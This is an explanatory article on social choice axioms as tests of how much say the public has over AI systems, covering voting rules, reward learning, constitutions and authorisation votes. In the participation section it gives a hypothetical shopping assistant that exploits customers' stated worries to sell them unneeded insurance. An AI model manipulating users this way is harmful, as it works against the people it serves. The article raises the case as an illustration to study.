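# Social choice axioms as criteria for judging public control of AI systems

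## What a social choice axiom is and how the public can steer an AI system

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a single decision. Elections are its best-known subject, but economists and philosophers have also applied it to juries, committees and the distribution of income, and since about 2024 a growing number of computer scientists have applied it to artificial intelligence. Companies train AI systems on human judgements about good behaviour. People disagree in those judgements, and a system cannot follow all of them at once, so some procedure has to settle the disagreement. Social choice theorists judge such procedures by axioms. An axiom is a precisely stated property that a method of collective decision should have, such as treating all participants alike. A mathematician can either prove that a method has the property or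 show that it doesn't with one counterexample.

The terms come from voting but apply more broadly. A voter is any person or group whose preferences count, such as a citizen in an election, a survey participant, a paid worker who rates chatbot answers, or a member of the public whom the system affects. An option is anything the group could choose, such as a candidate, a model's response, a written principle, or a numerical safety threshold. The profile is the full list of all voters' preferences. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into a result, which may be one winning option, a ranking, or a probability for each option.

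A rule is a function, so it can be written as a table that lists the result for each possible profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses such tables to count the possible rules. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, there are eight possible profiles. If ties are allowed, each profile can have three results (either option wins or they tie), which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. These include majority rule, the rule that always selects the first voter's choice, and the rule under which the option with fewer votes wins.

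Axioms reduce this number. In 1952 Kenneth May set four requirements for a rule that chooses between two options. The rule must accept every possible profile. Its result must depend on the votes and not on who cast them (anonymity). If every voter switches sides, the result must switch too (neutrality). If some voters move towards an option, the result must never move away from it, and a tie must break in its favour (positive responsiveness). May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four requirements, which eliminates the other 6,560.

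We can also use the theorem to see which axiom an excluded rule breaks. Unequal voting weights break anonymity, and a two-thirds requirement with a fixed default breaks neutrality. Sometimes people want a rule to favor the default, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. A rule that kept an AI system off the market unless two thirds of voters approved it would also break neutrality, and its supporters could reasonably say that they intended this.

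### One profile, two winners

May's theorem applies only to choices between two options. With three, reasonable rules can produce different results. Suppose 60 out of 100 people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40 rank B first, C second and A third.

Plurality, the rule that most elections use, elects the option with the most first places, which is A. A is also the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, because 60 people prefer A to B and the same 60 prefer A to C. The Borda count instead gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so with three options a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none.

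| Option | First places | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins the Borda count. An option's Borda score equals the total votes it receives in its head-to-head contests. A gets 60 votes against B and 60 against C, for a score of 120. B gets only 40 against A but all 100 against C, for a score of 140. The two methods can disagree because the Borda count depends on how large the margins are, while Condorcet's test depends on how many contests an option wins.

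The same profile shows how the axiomatic method works. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank the first above the second. A proof that the Borda count satisfies unanimity has to cover every profile. Whichever of two options stands higher on a ballot gets at least one more point from that ballot, so an option that stands higher on every ballot must finish with more points. In the example, everyone prefers B to C, and B finishes 100 points ahead. Another axiom requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Borda count fails to do so on the 60/40 profile, which is enough to show that it violates the axiom, whatever it does on other profiles.

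Although plurality chose A here, it fails that test in other elections. *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Procaccia and Singh, 2026), gives an example with five voters. Two rank option *a* first, while the other three each have a different favourite and all rank *a* last. Plurality elects *a*, although a majority prefers option *b* to each of the others.

One can argue that A should win the 60/40 vote because a clear majority prefers it to either alternative, or that B should win because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began this argument in eighteenth-century France, and it remains unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

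The mathematician Donald Saari has offered perhaps the most persuasive defence of Borda's side. A Condorcet winner need not exist. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. Because the three ballots are symmetrical, Saari proposes to cancel them out and decide by the ballots that remain. In one of Condorcet's own examples, with 81 voters, this leaves 48 people, of whom 28 rank B first and 20 rank A first, although A was the Condorcet winner among all 81. This is a good argument for B in that case, but it doesn't apply to the 60/40 profile, which contains no such cycle. There the case for B has to rest on how strongly 40 people object to A.

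Procaccia and Singh end their notes with an example of 100 voters and five options in which four kinds of voting rule pick four different winners from the same votes. The rules are plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and those that always elect a Condorcet winner. Choosing the rule therefore decides the outcome, which is why Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes the choice of method as "itself a value judgment".

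Choosing axioms still requires value judgements, but ones that people can argue about more easily. It is easier to say whether an option that 60 people in 100 rank first should be able to lose than to judge the Borda count in the abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the word "axiom" can mislead here, because axioms of social choice, unlike those of geometry, are not supposed to be more or less beyond doubt. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory, also called these conditions value judgements. There are other grounds for preferring one rule to another. Plurality has many known defects but remains the most widely used rule, in good part because everyone understands it.

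### Three channels of public influence

Developers make decisions that affect the public at almost every stage of building an AI system, from selecting training data to choosing which sources a finished chatbot may consult. People's preferences can influence a system most directly through comparisons of responses, written principles, and decisions about whether the system may go into use.

The first channel is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model trained only on large amounts of text may give unhelpful or harmful answers, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human preference data as a substitute for this formula. Annotators, usually paid, see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a scoring function, the reward model, to predict these choices.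 This step is called reward learning. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well. RLHF is now one of several training methods, and the one that social choice theorists have studied most closely.

Standard reward learning assumes that there is one true scale of quality and that annotators who disagree are misreading it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when annotators disagree because they want different things, fitting the score aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to. The paper adds that, with unlimited comparisons and a scoring function that can give each response any score, the usual method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. If 100 annotators split 60/40 as above over three answers to a contested question, A, B and C, and compared every pair equally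 often, B would get the highest score.

The second channel is written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applies it. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own draft answers, and a model also judges which of two responses fits them better. Those judgements replace the human comparisons used in RLHF. Such documents are in current use. In a 2026 assessment of its model Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model had criticised a rule in its Constitution about obeying hard constraints.

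When an AI system follows a written constitution, a voter's influence depends on having a say over the text. The voters are the people the developers consult, the options are candidate principles, and the vote selects several principles instead of one. The method's developers say they wrote their first constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way". A later process gathers principles from members of the public, but without formal guarantees about how it combines their views.

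The third and least developed channel is direct decisions on deployment. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes several forms it could take. The simplest is a yes/no vote, before development begins, on whether anyone should build an AI system for a given purpose. A more flexible form is conditional consent. People affected by a system that filters job applications might accept it only if tests show its bias is low enough, so they would vote on which measurements count and on the threshold that the finished system must meet. They may need a second vote after the tests, because it can be unclear whether the system has met the threshold.

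Existing theory covers parts of this problem. Choosing a few measurements from a long list resembles electing a committee. To set a single threshold, a rule could take the median of the voters' proposals, which limits the influence of extreme ones. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing the measurements and thresholds together. They also want voters to authorise each use of a general-purpose system separately, which would require a great many votes.

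The three channels differ in how much a voter has to know. Almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. Fewer people can foresee how a written principle will change a model's behaviour, and fewer still can say what error rate is tolerable in a hiring tool. For technical decisions such as this, Bachmann and colleagues suggest deliberative councils, or expert organisations that act on the public's behalf.

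### From Arrow to "collective control"

Condorcet and Borda studied how particular voting methods behaved. In 1951, Arrow instead started from properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. He proved that for three or more options, no method of producing a collective ranking meets all of a short list of plausible requirements. His approach of starting from properties has probably influenced later research more than the theorem itself, because it let theorists examine all possible rules at once.

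Proposals to apply social choice theory to AI began to appear in the late 2010s. By 2018 some researchers had argued that aligning an AI system with human values requires a method of social choice, because people disagree about ethics. Others had built a system that asked people to compare pairs of outcomes in moral dilemmas, learned a model of each person's judgements, and decided new cases by a vote among the models. Google DeepMind (2020) named social choice as one of three approaches to aligning AI when people hold different moral views. The other two were to look for existing agreement among moral traditions, and to ask which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

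In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, an early critique accepted by a journal in 2017, Baum (2020) argued that society has no single aggregate view for an AI system to follow. Designers must first decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation), and they can't leave any of these decisions to the system. To illustrate the measurement problem, Baum cited 41 studies of how much people discount the future. Estimated yearly rates ranged from −6%, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. An AI system could therefore give the future great weight or none, depending on which survey method its designers chose.

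Baum concluded that social choice does not spare developers from making ethical decisions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) came to a similar view in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, and added that aggregation often moves these decisions to places where they are hard to see. This is a strong objection to the hope that a vote will make an AI system neutral. It is a weaker objection to using axioms, since stating an axiom is one way to make a hidden decision visible. But axioms about aggregation are limited because they apply only once there is a profile, and by then someone has already settled standing and measurement.

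The idea reached a wider audience in machine learning with *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by twelve computer scientists, philosophers and mathematicians that drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They observed that computer scientists had studied social choice for years, with a regular workshop since 2006, but that hardly anyone had connected it with the training of modern AI systems. They raise Baum's three questions in practical form: which people should give feedback, in what format, and how developers should combine it. To show that the last question matters, they give an example of 23 voters' preferences for which three well-known rules each rank a different option first.

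Much of the work since then has concerned training, including *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (November 2026). That paper defines a distance between options, whereas the classic theory and most earlier studies treat them as an unstructured list. Bachmann and colleagues look beyond training. They want the public to have a say at every stage, from the first decision to build a system to its behaviour in use, which they call "collective control". They propose axioms as the standard for judging how real that say is. To apply them, they treat the finished AI system itself as an aggregation rule, with the people it affects as the voters and its possible outputs as the options.

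## Modelling an AI system as a voting rule

To test an AI system against an axiom, we first have to say which part of it corresponds to the ballots and which to the result. Bachmann and colleagues do this with one equation:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Here f is the whole AI system, X is the input (for a chatbot, the user's question) and Y is the output. There are n voters, and Pᵢ is what voter i has said about how the system should behave. The equation applies however these statements reach the system, for example through its training, its written principles, or instructions that the developer adds to each question.

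A voting rule has no counterpart to X. But when X is fixed, only the voters' statements can vary, and f selects one output based on their profile, so it is an aggregation rule. A chatbot is therefore a large family of aggregation rules, one for each question. It could treat its voters well on one question and badly on another, so a fair test has to cover many questions.

Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. It has ten voters. The educational authorities (P₁) ask for information about both public and private institutions. Parents' associations (P₂) want scholarships and admission requirements included. The other eight (P₃ to P₁₀) are educational institutions, each wanting its own agenda to feature prominently. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot replies with the top three computer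 science degrees in the country.

We can judge this reply by comparing it with others the chatbot could have given. Suppose it could have listed the same three degrees and added the scholarships and entry requirements for each. The parents' associations would prefer that, and the other nine voters might well be indifferent, since the same institutions appear either way. If so, the chatbot's reply is hard to defend, because one voter likes it less than the alternative and nobody likes it more. Now suppose the chatbot could have replaced one of the three degrees with a course at another institution. One institution would gain and another would lose, so agreement among the voters can't settle which reply is better. Only axioms about conflict apply, such as those that require equal treatment or a fair share of attention over many questions.

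### What the equation leaves out

Bachmann and colleagues do not count the company that builds or runs the system as a voter, because it decides what f is and so has a different kind of influence from everyone else. In social choice theory, a dictatorship is a rule that always selects one particular voter's favourite. Many AI systems ignore public input entirely, which they suggest is an even more extreme form of dictatorship.

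The voters' statements are also incomplete, because nobody can rank every reply a chatbot might give. Pᵢ is usually a sentence or a batch of comparisons, and another model has to infer which of two outputs the voter would prefer. In the university example, someone had to guess that the authorities would not mind a longer reply. If they do mind, the short reply is no longer a mistake. An apparent violation of an axiom can therefore come from the system or from the inference about what voters want, and finding out which may require asking the voters more questions.

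A system's task places hard limits on what it can produce, and voters may not know about them, so Bachmann and colleagues don't assume that the system can give even one voter their favourite output. Their version of unanimity forbids an output only if the system could have produced another one that everybody prefers, so it matters who sets the limits. If a developer removed every possible reply to a question except one, the system could never violate unanimity on that question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety constraint excludes, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. Without such a report, an outsider can't tell a reasonable safety rule from one that fixes the result before anyone votes.

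Most AI systems also behave partly at random, so varied replies to the same question are not evidence of public influence. A system may give many different replies even if its behaviour does not depend on anyone's vote.

Finally, the equation covers only preferences about outputs. A person might object to any automated hiring tool, however well it works, or to the way a developer collected its data. For such objections, Bachmann and colleagues turn to the decisions developers make while building a system.

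### Matching each stage with a type of vote

They go through the stages of development and match each one with a problem that social choice theorists have already studied.

| Stage | Options | What voters state | Matching voting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation: what to measure | Possible measurements, such as bias or error rate | Which ones matter to them | Electing a committee |
| Authorisation: how good is good enough | Numerical thresholds | The minimum they would accept | Median-based rules |
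| Training data | Shares of different types of data | The mix they want, or types to exclude | Dividing a budget (portioning) |
| Labels | Possible labels for one item | The label that fits best, or a probability for each | Plurality and its alternatives, or rules that return probabilities |
| Architecture and training settings | Technically workable designs | Minimum requirements, such as energy use | Electing a single winner, or vetoing designs |
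| Fine-tuning | Model responses, or written principles | Comparisons of responses, or views on principles | Combining comparisons, or electing a committee |
| Behaviour in use | Information sources, and principles for handling conflicts | The mix they want, or vetoes | Portioning, and votes on principles in advance |

Portioning, which *Satisfactory Budget Division* (2025) also discusses, means dividing one unit of budget among several projects according to voters' preferences. For training data, the projects are types of data, such as news, books and online forums. People may well have views about the mix, though few have views about individual documents. Developers could use the result as a target for the dataset's composition or as a set of weights. Rules from other stages don't always work here. Suppose three voters each want the dataset to consist entirely of a different type of data.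 The median share for each type is then zero, so a rule that used the medians would leave the dataset empty.

If three of five annotators call a comment abusive, a developer can record it as abusive (a hard label) or as 60% abusive (a soft label). When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a bicycle, theorists treat votes as noisy evidence and look for the rule most likely to recover the truth, an approach called "epistemic" voting. Questions such as whether a joke is offensive often have no correct answer. For those, a hard label discards a legitimate minority view that a soft label keeps.

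Architecture is probably the hardest stage to open to the public. Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily cite technical needs as a reason to ignore public opinion. One solution is for developers to list workable designs and for voters to choose among them, though this gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list. Another is to let voters veto designs they find unacceptable and leave the final choice to the developers.

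Voters can't vote on every question an AI system receives once it is in use, so they have to choose general principles beforehand. The recommender system SCRUF-D comes closer to voting on each case. It contains several software agents, each representing a different idea of fairness. For every recommendation, one voting procedure selects which agents take part, and another combines their rankings with the system's own. Experts currently choose the agents, but Bachmann and colleagues suggest that each agent could represent a group of stakeholders instead.

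### Voting on whether to allow a system

A vote on authorisation may reasonably approve nothing, whereas an election normally has to produce a winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this kind of vote, which they call "collective consent", in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* In their model, each voter gives every option a utility and says which options are acceptable. Any number of options may pass, including none.

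The simplest rule passes an option if a fixed share of voters accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that only these threshold rules judge each option independently of the others while meeting three milder axioms: anonymity, equal treatment of options that every voter rates the same, and a guarantee that an option never stops passing because one more voter accepts it.

A headcount does not distinguish between 30 people in 100 who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons and 30 who all consider it one of the worst on the list. Dong and colleagues therefore propose another rule, the disapproval veto core, under which a group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all agree that a large enough share of the options is better. The smaller the group, the larger this share has to be. With ten options, a group of 30 in 100 has to agree that at least eight are better.

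This protects minorities, but the protection depends on which options are listed. If a developer added ten designs that the group of 30 considered even worse, the group would prefer only eight or nine of the 20 options to the original one and could no longer block it. The rule works best when the developer doesn't control what goes on the list.

Some organisations require every reviewer to approve a system before release. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, point out that a mixture of systems may pass when no single system would. For example, a company could send most of its traffic to one model and the rest to a safer one. In their numerical example, three stakeholders score three options, and each has a private minimum acceptable score.

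| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture (25%, 60%, 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No option on its own is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but the mixture is. Choo and colleagues give a procedure in which stakeholders only answer whether they accept or reject a proposal. It either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists, in which case the developer has to change the options. In the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so the method suits a review panel better than a whole population.

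The example also assumes that people judge a mixture by its average. That is reasonable for something like speed or accuracy. But a stakeholder who thinks the first option could cause a disaster is unlikely to accept it for a quarter of users just because the average looks good.

### How training differs from an election

The comparison with voting is loosest for RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) sets out the differences. Election candidates form a short, fixed list, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. A language model generates its own options, without practical limit, and annotators see only a sample. Twenty responses to one prompt make 190 pairs, and 1,000 responses make 499,500. Each annotator judges a few pairs, with no guarantee of seeing any particular one.

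Dai and Fleisig also define an option differently from Bachmann and colleagues. They count a prompt together with its response as one option, because a reward model must be able to score any such pair. Annotators, however, only compare responses to the same prompt. Their choices don't show whether a good answer to a medical question is better than a good poem, so Dai and Fleisig have to assume that such comparisons make sense. Bachmann and colleagues avoid this assumption by holding the prompt fixed, but this gives them a separate rule for every prompt, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Their definition is easier to apply to a finished system, while Dai and Fleisig's is closer to how training works.

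A reward model must generalise beyond the judgments it is trained on, whereas an election only requires counting the votes cast. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three directions of generalisation: from the responses that annotators judged to new responses, from selected prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to everyone else. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats generalisation as a sampling problem. In its model, each sample records a randomly drawn person's answer to a randomly drawn yes/no issue, and the chosen policy is the one that agrees with the most answers. Qiu proves that, if the sample is large enough, this policy will be close to the best available one for the whole population.

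The sample size needed depends on how flexible the set of possible policies is. Qiu measures this flexibility by the largest number of issues on which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The sample size that guarantees a good result grows roughly in proportion to this number, because a very flexible set will contain some policy that fits the sample by luck. It also grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the error we are willing to accept, so halving the error takes more than four times as many answers. Large language models are very flexible, so the guarantee requires a large sample. The proof also requires a random sample of the population, and as Dai and Fleisig note, annotators are not always representative of it.

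These differences affect the axioms. Dai and Fleisig argue that an axiom for reward learning has to apply to scores instead of winners and cover options and people that were not in the training data. Some axioms have no clear equivalent, such as the requirement that an option must win if a majority ranks it first. Others change meaning. Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet axiom requires one option to score higher than another if voters prefer it *on average*, taking into account how strongly each voter feels. If 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, the average can favour B even though the majority prefers A. A result about this version therefore may not apply to majority rule.

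Lastly, the public never meets the reward model. What affects people is the language model that developers train against it, and Halpern and colleagues warn that good properties in the first need not carry over to the second. In the standard method, the final model gives a response with a probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × exp(β × score)

where β controls how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by only 0.1. With β = 1, the final model gives the better-scoring response about 52% of the time, and with β = 50, more than 99%. The reward model is the same in both cases and ranks the responses in the same order, but with the higher setting the people who prefer the other response will almost never see it.

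### Choosing a model by its effects on people

In training, developers adjust a model's parameters, a very long list of numbers on which nobody could sensibly vote. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, we can instead choose among a model's effects on people and then work back to the parameters.

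They consider a model that answers a stream of questions, each with two possible answers. A list of features describes every answer, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. For a question z, let α be the difference in features between the two answers, and let p be the probability that the model gives the first. The model's *impact* is then

ψ = average over all questions of α × (p − ½)

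A person's gain from the model, compared with tossing a coin on every question, is the sum of the entries of ψ, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. The impact is therefore all we need to know about the model to calculate how well each person does.

Suppose a model receives two kinds of question equally often, each with two possible answers. For the first kind, one answer is more detailed, and for the second, one is more cautious. Ana gains 2 units of utility from a detailed answer and loses 1 from a cautious one. Ben loses 1 from a detailed answer and gains 3 from a cautious one.

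| Model's behaviour | Ana's gain over a coin toss | Ben's gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Always detailed, never cautious | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| Never detailed, always cautious | −0.75 | 1.00 |
| Always detailed, always cautious | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Half and half on both | 0 | 0 |

The third model is a good compromise because Ana and Ben each get their way on the kind of question that matters more to them. RLHF would not produce it if both always chose the answer they prefer, because their comparisons would show which answer each prefers but not how much they care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same impact as picking an annotator at random for each question and copying that person's choice, provided that the training questions resemble those the model is asked in use. Ana and Ben disagree on both kinds of question, so this procedure produces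 the last row.

The paper's main theorem shows that the set of all impacts a model can have is convex, meaning that any blend of two possible impacts is also possible, and that every impact inside the set corresponds to essentially one setting of the parameters. Impacts on the edge of the set, such as those of a model that always gives the same kind of answer, can only be approached. We can therefore decide how the benefits should fall and then calculate which model produces that result. We can also add conditions, such as that nobody should do worse than they would from a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that setting such a minimum amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

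The experiments used data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. Both RLHF and a model that maximised total welfare left some of these annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors limited these losses, but stricter floors lowered the average gain, mostly because a small number of people had preferences that others could accommodate only by giving up a lot.

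These figures are calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody asked the annotators whether they liked the resulting models. The theorem also requires a fixed list of features that captures what people care about (the chatbot test used 15) and a good estimate of which questions the model will receive. If the list omits something that matters to people, or if training changes the features, the guarantees hold only approximately. The method doesn't yet handle questions with more than two possible answers, whereas a chatbot, unlike an election, has a practically unlimited choice of responses.

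## Equal treatment, participation and monotonicity

Some axioms make sense however many responses a chatbot can give, because they only concern how changes in voters' inputs affect the outcome. Anonymity, participation and monotonicity are the most basic of these. As before, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) is the system's output for the question X when n voters have stated their preferences.

Anonymity requires the output to stay the same if any two voters, i and j, swap inputs:

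f(X, …, Pᵢ, …, Pⱼ, …) = f(X, …, Pⱼ, …, Pᵢ, …)

A member of the public who comments on a chatbot's principles would then know that the same comment from a government minister would count no more than theirs.

Participation requires that no voter gets a worse outcome by taking part than by staying away. If ≿ᵢ means "at least as good for voter i as", then

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≿ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ)

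Participation means that no one gets a result they like less by taking part than by abstaining, which is also how *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) defines it for elections. If a developer's survey met this criterion, people could be sure that answering it wouldn't lead to a worse result for them than not answering.

Monotonicity requires that raising an option in someone's ranking never hurts that option. If the system chooses Y, and some voters then move Y up without changing the order of the other options, it must still choose Y. If the system chooses at random, the change must not make Y less likely. Under such a rule, praising an answer can't make the system less likely to give it.

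A procedure can satisfy anonymity and still give people unequal influence. Suppose one annotator judges 500 pairs of responses and another judges five. If they swapped their sets of judgments, the pooled data would be the same, so reward learning satisfies anonymity even though one annotator supplied a hundred times as much data as the other. An election avoids this by giving everyone a ballot of the same size. But formally equal voters can also end up with unequal influence if AI delegates speak for them and some delegates argue better than others.

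Participation can fail in a way that has no close counterpart in elections. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an AI system may use people's stated preferences to advance its core objective at their expense. For example, a shopping assistant could ask customers what worries them and use the answers to sell them insurance they don't need, leaving them worse off than if they had said nothing.

### How extra support can make an option lose

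Ordinary voting rules break these axioms too, without anyone intending it. Instant-runoff voting breaks both participation and monotonicity. Suppose 100 voters rank three policies for a chatbot:

- 39 rank A over B over C
- 35 rank B over C over A
- 26 rank C over A over B

C has the fewest first places and drops out. Its voters prefer A to B, so A wins by 65 to 35.

Now suppose 10 of the 35 B voters change their minds and rank A over B over C. A has 49 first places, C has 26 and B has 25, so B drops out instead. B's remaining voters prefer C to A, so C wins by 51 to 49, and A loses because ten more people ranked it first.

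If those 10 voters stay home instead, B again drops out with 25 first places, and C beats A by 51 to 39. The ten rank C second and A last, so they do better by not voting. This is called the no-show paradox. A single voter can cause it, because if the ten left one at a time, one voter's departure would change the winner from A to C.

Both failures come from the order of elimination. A beats B head-to-head but loses to C, so A can win only if B is the other finalist, and the ten voters' decision eliminates B before the final. Extra support makes A lose only if exactly ten B voters switch, since nine or eleven would produce a tie and any other number would leave A the winner. Any group of 10 to 21 voters would get a better result by staying home.

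Other rules handle the same ballots differently. Maximin, in the table below, chooses the option that does best in its worst head-to-head contest.

| What the ten voters do | Instant-runoff winner | Borda winner | Maximin winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank B over C over A | A | B | A |
| Switch to A over B over C | C | A | A |
| Stay home | C | A | A |

Under the Borda count, the ten voters get their favourite option if they vote and their least favourite if they stay home. It always satisfies participation and monotonicity. A ballot gives more points to the options it ranks higher, so a new voter can't help an option overtake one they prefer. The winner therefore either stays the same or changes to something the new voter likes better. Moving an option up a ballot gives it points and takes points only from the options it passes, so a winning option can't lose as a result.

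With at least four options and enough voters, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violates participation. For exactly three options, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) prove in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that such a rule can satisfy participation only if it always picks a maximin winner, provided that duplicating the whole electorate doesn't change the result. Maximal lotteries, which choose at random using probabilities that no other set of probabilities beats in expected majority support, violate monotonicity.

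### What a comparison does in training

With unlimited data and an independent score for each response, reward learning ranks responses as the Borda count does, so we might expect it to be monotone. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard family of such models is monotone. But these models give a score of zero to any response that nobody has compared, so they are little use for a chatbot. A practical reward model has to calculate scores from features that many responses share, so a comparison can have unintended effects on the scores.

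Fageot and colleagues show this using a model with only two features. Suppose the features are the number of warnings and the number of examples in an answer, and the model currently gives 1 point per warning and 0.8 per example.

| Answer | Warnings | Examples | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An annotator now says that *a* is better than *b*. The two differ only in their warnings, so training can raise *a* relative to *b* only by making each warning worth less. If the value of a warning falls to half a point, *a* loses half its score and drops below *c*, which the annotator never saw.

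The model's inference is defensible, because someone who prefers one warning to two may well prefer none to one, and developers train reward models to draw inferences of this kind. But the annotator may have thought that one warning was exactly right, and this model can't represent that view because each extra warning changes its score by the same amount. Fageot and colleagues warn that people who notice such effects might want to withdraw their data or start giving tactical answers.

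They also prove that a model can generalise and still be monotone. In one example, an online video's score is its channel's score plus a score of its own. However, the proof covers only models that add up weighted features, and only certain sets of features. When they generated features at random, monotonicity became much less likely as the number of options grew relative to the number of features. That is discouraging for chatbots, which have vastly more possible responses than features.

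In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of Meta's Llama with direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that adjusts the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. After each training step they checked the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. Either score could rise or fall, so a step that should have promoted a response sometimes demoted it. This confirms that the problem occurs in real models, but the experiment did not measure how often it affects the finished system.

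Bareilles and colleagues could prove only a weaker guarantee for most such methods. If a model has settled at an optimum and we add one comparison with a very small weight, the gap between the preferred and the rejected response won't shrink. But the preferred response can still become less likely. For example, its probability could fall from 20% to 15% while that of the rejected response fell from 20% to 10%. The preferred response would then be one and a half times as likely as the rejected one, but 15 percentage points would have gone to responses that the annotator never compared. Bareilles and colleagues also found a condition under which the preferred response's own score can't fall, but it involves every possible response at once, and they think it very unlikely that any language model meets it.

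### A system that ignores everyone

Suppose a developer collects the views of a million people and discards them, so that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X). Bachmann and colleagues observe that this system satisfies anonymity, because it ignores everyone and so treats them equally. It also satisfies participation, since the outcome is the same whether or not someone takes part, and monotonicity, since moving an option up a ballot changes nothing. It is strategy-proof too, because no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences.

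The central weakness of these axioms is that they only forbid public input from having the wrong effect, so a developer can satisfy them by giving it no effect. They therefore need a companion test of whether input can change the outcome. The least demanding is non-imposition, which requires that for every option, some profile of preferences would make the rule choose it. Unanimity is stronger because it requires an option to win whenever everyone prefers it to all the others.

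The result of either test depends on who lists the options. A system with only one possible reply can't violate Bachmann and colleagues' version of unanimity, so an auditor would need an independent list of possible replies, perhaps taken from the same model under different instructions. If a system replies at random, the auditor also has to check whether the votes change the probabilities of the replies.

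Passing these tests doesn't guarantee the public much influence, either. Imagine a company that will release its planned model unless all of a million voters prefer an alternative. This rule satisfies anonymity, participation, monotonicity, strategy-proofness, non-imposition and unanimity, yet the public will almost certainly never change the company's decision. Of the conditions in May's theorem, it breaks only neutrality, which forbids favouring one option. A rule that lets one person decide everything satisfies all of these axioms except anonymity. So the axioms are much more informative together, and we learn very little from a developer who reports passing only one or two of them.

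### When people have unequal stakes

Anonymity can also be too strict, because it rules out giving more say to people who are more affected. Bachmann and colleagues accept that such people may deserve more say. A system that screens benefit claims, for example, affects claimants far more than other taxpayers. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give examples from ordinary politics where a majority with little to gain can outvote a minority with a lot at stake, including mask rules for people with weak immune systems, wheelchair ramps, and public transport for people who can't afford a car.

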